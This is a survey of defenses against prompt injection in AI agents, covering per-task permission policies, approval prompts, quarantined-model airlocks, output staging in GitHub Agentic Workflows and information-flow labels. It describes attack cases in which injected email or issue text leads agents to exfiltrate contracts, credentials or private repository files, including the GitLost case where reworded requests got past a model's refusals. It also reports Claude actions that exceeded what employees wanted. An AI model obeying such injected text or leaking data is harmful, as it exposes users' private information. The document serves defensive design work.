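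In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) compared fixed policies with Conseca, their system for writing a new policy for each task. They gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email, and averaged the results over five trials.

| Policy | Jobs completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 | Yes |
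| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The strict policy was useless because every job involved changing something. The last column is weaker evidence than the others because it rests on one planted email, in which an employee asked for messages about urgent security flaws. The jobs were also invented.

A fixed limit also doesn't specify what the user has asked for. *Beyond OAuth* gives the example of a $500 cap on an agent's payments. If the user tells the agent to pay $100, the cap doesn't entitle it to pay $499. The cap is still useful as an upper limit, and Surapani and colleagues note that an operator's policy may prohibit something a user requests.

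### Progent: rules that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name in which a language model writes the rules and ordinary software enforces them. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments, such as a particular recipient, a maximum amount or a pattern that a file name must match. The software checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the software stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

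If Ruth asks whether her accountant has replied, the model might write a single rule that allows searches for mail from the accountant. No rule allows sending, so the assistant can't send the contract no matter what it reads.

Other requests need permissions that nobody can work out at the start. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. It turns out to contain a request to summarise the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the policy has to change. Progent handles each change in steps:

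1. A model looks at the user's request and the agent's latest call, but not at the result, and decides whether the policy may need an update.
2. If so, the model reads the result as well and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver checks whether *A*(new) ⊆ *A*(old).
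4. If the new policy allows nothing extra, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval.

Alice's list leads to an expansion that adds permission to read recent mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model proposes a rule that allows posts only to that name. This rule narrows the agent's permissions, so it takes effect at once. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model follows the instruction and proposes permission to send mail, the solver detects the expansion and Progent holds it for approval.

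Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that the set of permitted calls can't grow unless somebody approves. In their tests, only 6% of updates expanded the set, so approving them took little effort. The guarantee doesn't cover calls that the policy already allows. In the example, the agent could have posted to anyone on Slack before the policy was narrowed.

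Operators can add fixed rules, which Progent checks before the ones the model generates. A fixed rule overrides the generated policy whether it forbids a call or allows one. If Ruth's fixed rules allow mail to clients, her assistant may write to them even during a task that only requires reading. Fixed rules therefore work best alongside generated ones when most of them forbid calls.

### Conseca: rules with reasons

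Conseca writes its policy once, at the start of the task. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, some example policies and any context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, this context included email addresses and file names, but not the contents of messages. The model returns constraints on each tool, with a reason in plain language. Ordinary software then checks every proposed action and passes the reason for any refusal back to the agent.

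For the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", Conseca produced a policy that forbids deleting mail. It allows sending if the sender is the user, the recipient's address matches a pattern for the company's domain, and the subject contains "urgent".

The written reasons let a person review the policy without reading code, but they can differ from the constraints. In this example, the reason limits recipients to people on the user's list of work contacts, but the pattern that the software enforces accepts any address containing the company's domain name. A user who approved the policy after reading only the reason would unknowingly allow email to people who aren't on the list. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts to check that the reasons match the constraints.

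### PAuth: rules derived by the services

PAuth, the design in *Beyond OAuth*, has each service derive its own rules, because the agent may be hijacked or infected with malware. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user signs the text of her request, and her software sends it to every service involved.
2. Each service uses its own language model to translate the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside content.
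3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines each call to that service, including any conditions. This extract is called a slice, and the service turns it into rules without ever running the program.
4. When a service returns a value, it signs a record of the value and of how it was produced. The next service uses these records to check that the agent computed its arguments as the slice requires.

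Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit-card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase's slice allows a transfer to Citi of

*amount* = *balance* / 4, provided that *balance* > 1,000.

Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the record, so Chase accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301 or pay someone else, Chase asks the user. An ordinary OAuth scope couldn't express this rule, because nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

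In a test of 100 tasks whose wording the researchers had made explicit, PAuth authorized every task and stopped all 634 calls that departed from them. *Beyond OAuth* argues that a mistranslation would usually cause only an unnecessary question, because a faulty rule would have to match an attacker's values by chance to allow an attack. This argument is persuasive for a wrong account number but less so for a missing condition. For example, if the translation left out "over $1,000", Chase would pay a quarter of any balance.

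Adoption is the larger obstacle, because the full design requires Ruth's mail and document services to run language models that read the text of her requests, and she can't make them do that. For less sensitive services, *Beyond OAuth* proposes that an organization run a trusted proxy, which does this work and then calls the unchanged service through OAuth. Ruth's company could use one, but the protection would then depend on the proxy's security.

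### Can a model write its own permission?

Letting a model decide what the agent may do seems circular if hostile text can steer models. An attacker whose text reaches the model that writes the policy could get it to grant the permission he needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this objection to Progent's policy updates, which it says depend too much on careful prompting. It recommends that a separate model evaluate each update in isolation from the agent's model.

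The usual reply is that in all three systems, a model writes the initial policy before the agent reads anything untrusted, so a stranger's email arrives too late to influence it. This is a good reply when the request contains everything the policy needs, as many requests do. With policy updates turned off, Progent's initial policy still cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 39.9% to 2.5%.

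Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to do whatever her accountant asks in this morning's email. The accountant wants last year's invoices sent to a colleague, at an address Ruth has never used. Ruth mentioned neither the invoices nor the address in her request, so no policy written from it can name them.

Conseca's model has to guess what to permit. If it leaves out permission to send mail, the task fails, and if it allows mail to anyone, the policy no longer protects Ruth from other messages. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca has trouble with requests such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". In their test with the planted email, Conseca refused to forward the security messages in every job except the one that told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

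Progent can read the accountant's email and propose the extra permission. The solver can prove that the new policy is wider, but it can't check whether the accountant wrote the email or whether Ruth would agree to the request. The operator can set Progent to refuse all expansions, which stops the task, or to accept them all, but then the guarantee no longer holds. Otherwise somebody, usually Ruth, has to decide.

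PAuth also ends up asking the user. It treats any value that the agent must find in a file or message as unpredictable, so no actual value can match the rule. In the researchers' test, 29 of the 100 tasks, as originally worded, led to a question for the user because they relied on such values or left out details. The agent can avoid the question by reading the file first and rewriting the request with the address filled in and highlighted. But then an agent that has read untrusted text has drafted its own permission, and the only check is whether the user reads it carefully before signing.

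The difficulty remains if a separate model handles permission updates. That model has to see the email to judge whether the task needs the new permission, and the attacker's text can then influence it too.

The reply also depends on the request being the user's own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher sent an employee a task to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Alongside routine steps, the task included one that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. A fixed rule against sending credentials out would have stopped it, but a policy derived faithfully from the request would have permitted it, because the employee had asked for it.

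### Do people read what they approve?

PAuth leaves the hardest decisions to the user, and so does Progent unless the operator automates its approvals. The most detailed public evidence on how users handle such decisions comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing files or running most commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and users should approve them. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated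 but not what the study measured.

The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people stop reading the prompts.

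Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In AgentForger, by contrast, the attacker disabled the users' protection.

### Fewer prompts

Anthropic first reduced the number of prompts with a sandbox, an area in which the agent can work freely. The operating system limits the agent, and any programs it starts, to certain directories and approved network addresses. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to reach something outside the sandbox. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. A sandbox suits coding because most of the work can stay inside it. It would spare Ruth fewer prompts about email, because a message has to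 leave the sandbox to be useful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) then automated the approvals by having a language model review the agent's actions in place of the user. Safe operations, such as reading files, skip the review. For the rest, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. This is another answer to the circularity objection, since hostile text in a file can't reach the reviewer directly. But if the agent acts on a name that the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found it in a search or made it up.

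In the study with paid testers, this automatic review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had let through. It did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Ruth's instruction to handle anything routine could lead the reviewer to make the same mistake with the contract. Anthropic says the automatic review is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Anthropic's comparison with the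 testers shows only that the reviewer does better than people who have largely stopped paying attention.

### What an approval screen has to show

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that people engage more when asked about the work as a whole than when asked about a single command.

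The user also has to understand what they are being asked to approve. Anthropic expects developers to be able to judge a shell command, but it doesn't expect this of the office workers who use its Cowork product, so for Cowork it relied on a fixed boundary around the files the agent can reach.

PAuth's questions are a better model for Ruth. Chase would ask whether she wants to transfer $301 to Citi, while an OAuth consent screen would ask whether the agent may make transfers. For the contract email, a useful screen would include:

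- the action, with the actual file and the full address of the recipient
- how the action departs from her request, for example that she has never written to this address
- which message led the assistant to propose it
- whether she can undo it

Software outside the agent has to supply these facts from the call and its own records. If the agent writes the explanation, the stranger can influence what Ruth reads, and she could approve the action based on forged facts. The third item is the hardest to provide because the broker needs to know where the idea for a call came from.

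### Matching the author to the action

Each author is best at a different kind of decision, so a sensible design would use all three.

| Kind of action | Who should decide | Example for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Never needed, or too harmful to risk | The operator, in advance | Sending out passwords, or turning off approvals |
| Easy to undo and confined to a closed area | The operator, with no prompt | Editing a separate copy of the code |
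| Fully specified by the request | A model, before the agent reads anything untrusted | Sending a named file to a named person |
| Hard to undo, with details from something the agent has read | The user | Sending a contract to an address given in an email |

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, describes an engineer who uses automatic approval for all his own coding. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out.

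The division works less well for an open-ended request. If Ruth asks her assistant to handle anything routine in the morning's mail, most replies fall in the last row, because their details come from the messages. She would have to approve nearly all of them and would probably stop reading them by the fiftieth.

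## How does an airlock separate untrusted content from the tools?

If Ruth is going to stop reading approval screens, a designer can try to show her fewer of them by keeping strangers' words away from the model that proposes tool calls. A stage that does this is sometimes called an airlock, but the word has no settled technical meaning. Several products use the name, as does the virtual-machine design by Abdollahi and colleagues, which protects a broker from the agent. The word suits two mechanisms, an inbound one between untrusted content and the tools and an outbound one between a proposed change and whatever it would alter.

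### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model reads the user's requests and can use the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes data between the models.

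Suppose Ruth asks for a summary of her newest email, which happens to be the stranger's request for the contract.

1. The controller passes Ruth's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the newest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$VAR1`, and tells the privileged model only that `$VAR1` now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the real text in place of the name and sends it to the quarantined model.
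4. The quarantined model returns a summary. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and reports that the job is done.
5. The privileged model proposes showing Ruth the words "Your latest email, summarised:" followed by `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the summary and displays it.

The privileged model can pass `$VAR1` and `$VAR2` but never reads their contents, so the stranger's words can't make it open the contract. The quarantined model might follow those words, but it can't open anything.

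Ruth is still exposed because she reads the summary. Willison warns that hostile text could insert instructions into it for the user to copy private material into an outside website. The pattern also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it fails if she pastes in a stranger's text.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection. In 2025 he added a note that CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, addresses a flaw in his proposal.

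### What may cross

A summary is an easy case because the privileged model doesn't need the email's contents. If Ruth asks the assistant to handle anything routine, the privileged model needs some information about each message to choose an action, so the designer must decide what the quarantined model may send back.

Free text is the most useful kind of output the quarantined model can return, and the least safe. The model could summarize the stranger's email in two helpful sentences, but the email could also get it to copy out an instruction, which the privileged model would then read. The summary is therefore still untrusted content. Willison gives the same warning about any chain in which one model's output becomes another's input.

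In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let only four types of value cross the airlock: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance. (Willison had already made an exception for fixed categories.) For Ruth's mail, the list might be "invoice", "meeting", "document request" and "other". The stranger can get his email put under the wrong heading, but he can't add a new one.

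A few such values can mislead the privileged model but cannot instruct it. A longer list could carry an instruction, because twenty-two 32-bit integers can encode a 100-character English sentence, which a model might decode. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit the length of any list that crosses the airlock. The same reasoning favours limiting the range of each number, which they do in some of their designs, although their general definition allows any integer.

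With an opaque reference such as `$VAR1`, the privileged model receives no information from the attacker. But the attacker still controls the value, which takes effect wherever the controller inserts it. Suppose the stranger's email has crossed the airlock as "document request". The privileged model responds with a sensible-looking plan to have the quarantined model find the requested file and the reply address, store them as `$VAR3` and `$VAR4`, and send the file to that address. The controller then sends the stranger the contract, even though the privileged model has read none of his words.

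The pattern therefore protects the contract only if the plan doesn't take both the file and the recipient from the email. Either the privileged model has to avoid such plans, or a broker has to check the real values when the controller makes the call.

### How much work restricted values can do

Jacob and colleagues built three agents that need to make decisions based on untrusted text, and compared each with an unprotected version.

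The first agent shops online. A quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the test, one review contained a false warning that the product was banned. The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots, and the attacker asks for the user's whole calendar.

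The third agent fixes bugs from reports that anyone can file. The quarantined model reads the report and passes on a bug category, an estimate of the size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning model that has never seen the report writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report returns the number of the best plan, and the privileged model carries out that plan.

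| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Restricting the types barely reduced performance when the decision depended on a few numbers or dates. The bug-fixing agent, however, succeeded about a third less often, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to how much the ordinary prose in a bug report contributes to the repair. They point out that the agent's 45% success rate is close to what an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, achieved without any protection, and they expect the rate to rise with stronger models.

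The design guarantees that an injected sentence can't reach the privileged model, but the tests that produced the zeros confirmed this with only one prepared attack per agent. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from the guarantee. For example, someone who writes more than half of a product's reviews can set its median score. An attacker can also file a false bug report that directs the agent to working code and gives a misleading category, and the agent might damage the code while trying to repair it.

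The calendar agent has another weakness, which the tests could not reveal because Jacob and colleagues tested each email exchange separately. The meeting description passes through the airlock as an opaque reference, and the agent writes it into the user's calendar, which the privileged model is allowed to read. If the model can see descriptions the next time the user arranges a meeting, a stranger's text will reach it then.

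For each kind of task, developers also have to choose which values can cross the airlock. Choosing the set for the bug-fixing agent took considerable trial and error, and an assistant like Ruth's would need many such sets.

### Six patterns and their costs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists the dual-model pattern as one of six ways to build an agent. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

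| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any second step that depends on the first |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Reacting to something unexpected in the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Questions that require reading several documents together |
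| Dual model | A privileged model directs a quarantined one and handles its output by reference | Decisions that depend on the wording of the untrusted text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, which can call tools and quarantined models | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down beforehand |
| Context-minimization | Software removes the user's request from the model's input once the model has acted on it | Answers that take account of the user's exact words |

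The patterns block different attacks. In one example, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to his boss. A plan-then-execute agent fixes two calls in advance, one to read the calendar and one to write to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a call or change the address, but it can rewrite the entire message. Code-then-execute has the same weakness. Map-reduce is stricter. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still be misclassified and sent to the accounts department, but its author could get a file there anyway by submitting an invoice.

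Context-minimization defends against a hostile user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the request, including the instruction, from the model's context before the model writes the quote.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, dual model and code-then-execute suitable for an assistant that handles email and a calendar, but they list only the dual model for a software-engineering agent. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and prefer to ask which restricted agents would still be useful. Ruth's question about her accountant fits several of the patterns, but the instruction "Handle anything routine" fits none of them well, because the right steps depend on the messages'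 contents.

### Holding the agent's changes

An airlock on the way out lets the agent work with untrusted text but holds back its output. The most fully documented example is GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which an agent follows a team's plain-language instructions to do repository chores such as sorting bug reports or updating documentation. It is built on GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository. *Under the hood*, a GitHub post from March 2026, describes a design that assumes the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

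Suppose Ruth has such a workflow respond to new bug reports. GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out the stages:

1. The agent runs in a container with permission to read the repository but not to change it. Other components hold the tokens for GitHub's tools and for the model provider, and a firewall restricts the agent to approved network addresses.
2. When the agent wants to post a comment or change code, it calls a tool that records the proposal in a file. Nothing in the repository changes yet.
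3. After the agent has finished, a separate job has a language model examine the proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
4. Ordinary software rejects kinds of change that Ruth hasn't allowed, enforces limits on their number, such as three pull requests per run, and removes content such as unapproved web addresses.
5. Separate jobs apply what is left, each with only the permission it needs. The one that posts comments can't alter code.

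GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, expresses the central rule as a condition on every workflow:

*permissions*(agent job) ∩ *W* = ∅,

where *W* is the set of write permissions. The agent may hold a token for reading, but the credentials for writing exist only in the later jobs, so an attacker who takes over the agent gains no power to write directly.

The draft also contains a rule that would have helped with Ruth's contract. Unless the workflow's author decides otherwise, the agent writes a comment but doesn't choose where it goes. Trusted software identifies the issue that started the run, and the comment goes there.

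Holding the changes lets the software count and inspect all of them before any takes effect, which it can't do if it checks each call as it comes. However, the agent can't see the effect of a change and respond to it in the same run. This matters little for a pull request, which a colleague would normally review later anyway, but it would be more awkward for an assistant that negotiates a meeting by email.

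GitHub lists a remaining risk in the draft: the agent may produce content that looks legitimate, stays within every limit and is still inappropriate.

### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Labs, a security company's research group, published a demonstration of this. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

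Levi opened an issue in a public repository, written as a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the requested file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the model stopped refusing after Levi reworded the request a few times. The public repository was Noma's own, so this was a demonstration.

The outbound airlock worked as designed. The agent had no write permission, it asked to post a single comment, and the workflow's author had allowed comments. No rule kept material from a private repository out of a public one, and the same rule was missing in the earlier attack through GitHub's MCP server.

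Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in the product, but it could as easily be called a mistake in setting up the workflow. GitHub explains in its FAQ that a workflow can read other repositories only if its author supplies a personal access token that covers them, and Ruth's bug-report workflow would not need one. GitHub's documentation also lists overly permissive settings as one way the protection can fail. Still, a team could reasonably have believed that a product built to contain a hijacked agent would not publish the team's private files.

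The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not answer The Register's questions and had not added Noma's proposed warning about sharing access between repositories to its documentation. The article also reports Noma's view that no code can fix the flaw. That is probably right about the model's tendency to follow instructions in an issue, but ordinary software could block public posts after a run that has read private files. GitHub had announced in March that it was working on controls based on whether a repository is public or private. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* lists Noma's advice to users, which includes minimizing the agent's permissions and restricting what it can post publicly.

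GitHub's current documentation also describes an inbound control called integrity filtering. In public repositories, it hides content from the agent by default unless the author is an owner, member or collaborator. Because it filters by author, an outsider can't get past it by rewording the content. It is unclear whether it would have stopped Levi, because it filters what the agent fetches through its tools. The text of the issue that starts a workflow can reach the agent by another route, after a cleaning step that removes things like untrusted links. The filter would also hide a genuine bug report from a customer unless the team lowered the setting or a trusted reviewer approved the report.

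### Filters that guess

Many products rely on a filter that estimates whether a text is an attack, such as the classifier that missed the EchoLeak email. Given the drawbacks of the six patterns, such a filter is attractive because it is easy to add and doesn't restrict what the agent can do with the text it lets through.

Anything the filter misses arrives intact, and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure should have a higher chance of success.

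A stricter filter also raises more false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 messages are attacks, and the filter catches nearly all of them but flags 1% of harmless messages. It would flag about 10 attacks and 100 harmless messages, so most of Ruth's warnings would be false. Jacob and colleagues consider many existing detectors too prone to false alarms, and note that these need regular retraining as attacks change.

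A restriction on what can cross the airlock doesn't depend on recognising the attack. If the privileged model may receive only one of four categories, no wording of an email can add a fifth. Wording also can't give the agent write permission that its job lacks. These limits can also fail, through a bug or a careless setting.

GitHub uses both fixed limits and a probabilistic filter. The filter is the model that examines the proposed changes in the third stage. It reads what a hijacked agent wrote, so it could be hijacked too, but because it can only return pass or fail, the worst it can do is let through changes that the fixed limits already permit. Using a filter this way is sensible when the limits are tight, but in GitLost they permitted a single comment containing a private file.

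## Can the system track where data came from and stop it leaving?

In GitLost, the software that posted the agent's comment checked what kind of change it was, but had no record that the text came from a private repository. Information-flow control keeps such a record by labeling data with its origin and permitted readers, carrying the labels along when software copies or combines the data, and checking them before anything uses or sends it.

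Computer scientists worked out the basic method in the 1970s. Microsoft researchers adapted it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

### Two labels

The first label records whether the data is trusted. Ruth's own request is trusted, but a stranger's email is not, because the stranger could have written anything in it. The second label lists who may read the data. For example, a contract's permitted readers might be Ruth, her client and her accountant.

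When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter version of each label. If either piece is untrusted, so is the result. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

*readers*(*a* and *b* combined) = *readers*(*a*) ∩ *readers*(*b*).

If only Ruth and her accountant may read her notes on fees, a single summary based on both the contract and those notes may go to the accountant but not to the client.

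Because a language model might use any part of its input, Costa and colleagues give its output the combined labels of everything it read.

### The rule for sending mail

With these labels, a broker can apply a general rule to outgoing mail. It allows a message only if

*trust*(*recipients*) = trusted, and *recipients* ⊆ *readers*(*content*),

where the content includes any attachments. In words, the addresses must come from a trusted source, such as Ruth's request or her address book, and every recipient must be a permitted reader of everything in the message. Costa and colleagues also want the decision to send to come from trusted input, though the body may contain untrusted text, such as the results of a web search.

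The condition on readers limits the damage from a hijacking, because a hijacked assistant could send the contract only to people already allowed to see it, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking itself. The condition on trust prevents a stranger from choosing the recipient. On its own, it would let Ruth send the contract to her new insurer, on the assumption that she meant to. With both conditions, she would first have to add the insurer to the contract's readers.

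The contract email fails both conditions because the address came from a stranger's message and the stranger isn't permitted to read the contract. The broker can block the email without detecting that it's an attack.

### CaMeL, line by line

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies such rules to a program that a model writes in advance. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

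1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of her data, and turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
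5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small Python function. The policy examines the call and the labels on its arguments, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Suppose Ruth carelessly asks her assistant to send whoever wrote the newest email the document they want. The privileged model writes five lines:

| Line of the program | Trust in the result | Who may read the result | Decision |
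|---|---|---|---|
| `email = get_last_email()` | Untrusted | Ruth and the stranger | Allow |
| `title = ask_quarantined("Which document?", email)` | Untrusted | Ruth and the stranger | Allow |
| `address = ask_quarantined("Which address?", email)` | Untrusted | Ruth and the stranger | Allow |
| `file = open_document(title)` | Untrusted | Ruth | Allow |
| `send_email(address, file)` | | | Refuse |

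The fourth line opens the contract, which does no harm because nothing has left Ruth's accounts. The result depends on both the contract and the title the stranger supplied, and only Ruth may read both. The fifth line fails the policy check because the address is untrusted and the recipient may not read the file, so the interpreter doesn't make the call. According to Willison, CaMeL can ask the user about an unknown address instead of refusing.

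A system using only the dual-model pattern would have sent the contract. CaMeL keeps the two models separate but adds labels, so the interpreter can check the values the quarantined model returns.

If Ruth instead asks the assistant to send the contract to her accountant, the file name comes from her and the address from her contacts, so the message meets both conditions without a prompt.

### FIDES: labels inside an ordinary loop

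Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the last result. The simplest way to add labels to this loop is to give the whole conversation one label, but then a single untrusted email makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy blocks every consequential action afterwards.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each part's label with the conversation's label. It shows the model any part that wouldn't make the conversation's label stricter, and stores the rest in variables. The model might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of the body. The model can still pass that variable to another tool, and the software checks the variable's label before the call.

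Sometimes the model needs to know what a variable contains. It can open the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. FIDES can restrict the answer to a type such as yes or no, and include the type in the label. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ a choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. For example, the model can receive a yes or no on whether an email contains a meeting request, have the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, and pass the variable to the calendar. An attacker could still create a false appointment but couldn't add a call to send mail.

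### Two ways to use coarser labels

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes PFI, a system that labels data by whether it is trusted, but not by who may read it. PFI divides the work between a trusted agent with the user's full permissions and an untrusted agent that has almost none by default. The trusted agent sees untrusted data only as an identifier such as `#DATA0`. If it uses one in a call that the untrusted agent may not make, PFI stops and asks the user.

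For the contract email, PFI would show Ruth the stranger's address, where it came from and the call that would use it. The address's origin was the hardest item to supply for her approval screen, but PFI can show it because the software has tracked the address from the inbox to the call. PFI would also ask her before replying to any other address it found in an untrusted message. Kim and colleagues also describe a case where PFI checks too little. A user who has marked her calendar as trusted asks the agent to send her schedule to Alice, and PFI sends it without checking whether Alice may read the calendar.

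PFI also lets an agent follow instructions in a document, which stricter designs forbid. The trusted agent has to request the text as instructions, and the user has to approve it. The software then gives the trusted agent the full text, so the protection again depends on how carefully the user reads.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual values. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply regardless of what any program or agent is trying to do. A tool's labels record, among other things, whether it reads or changes something, how sensitive the operation is, and whether it returns personal or unfiltered data.

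As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information passes between tools and agents. Its rules describe forbidden paths through that graph. One rule blocks mail if the agent has used a tool that reads highly sensitive personal data. If Ruth's document folder is labelled as holding such data, the rule stops the contract email, but it also stops her from sending a contract to her insurer. Rules can examine the arguments of a call, so Ruth could add an exception for the insurer's address.

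| Design | What carries a label | Who assigns the first labels | How someone can relax them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Each value in the program | Whoever connects the tools | The user approves a call |
| FIDES | Each message, variable and part of a tool result | Software wrapped around each tool | The policy accepts short, restricted answers |
| PFI | Each tool result | Untrusted by default, unless a developer or user changes it | The user trusts a source once or always |
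| SEAgent | Each tool, agent and database | Developers, or a language model whose choices a person checks | The user allows a path once or always |

SEAgent gives the user these choices only when a rule requires it. It also allows any call that matches no rule by default, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults.

### Someone has to write the labels and the policies

A label can be no more reliable than the person or system that first assigned it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call this initial labelling under-specified. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. CaMeL, like the dual-model pattern, trusts anything Ruth pastes into her request.

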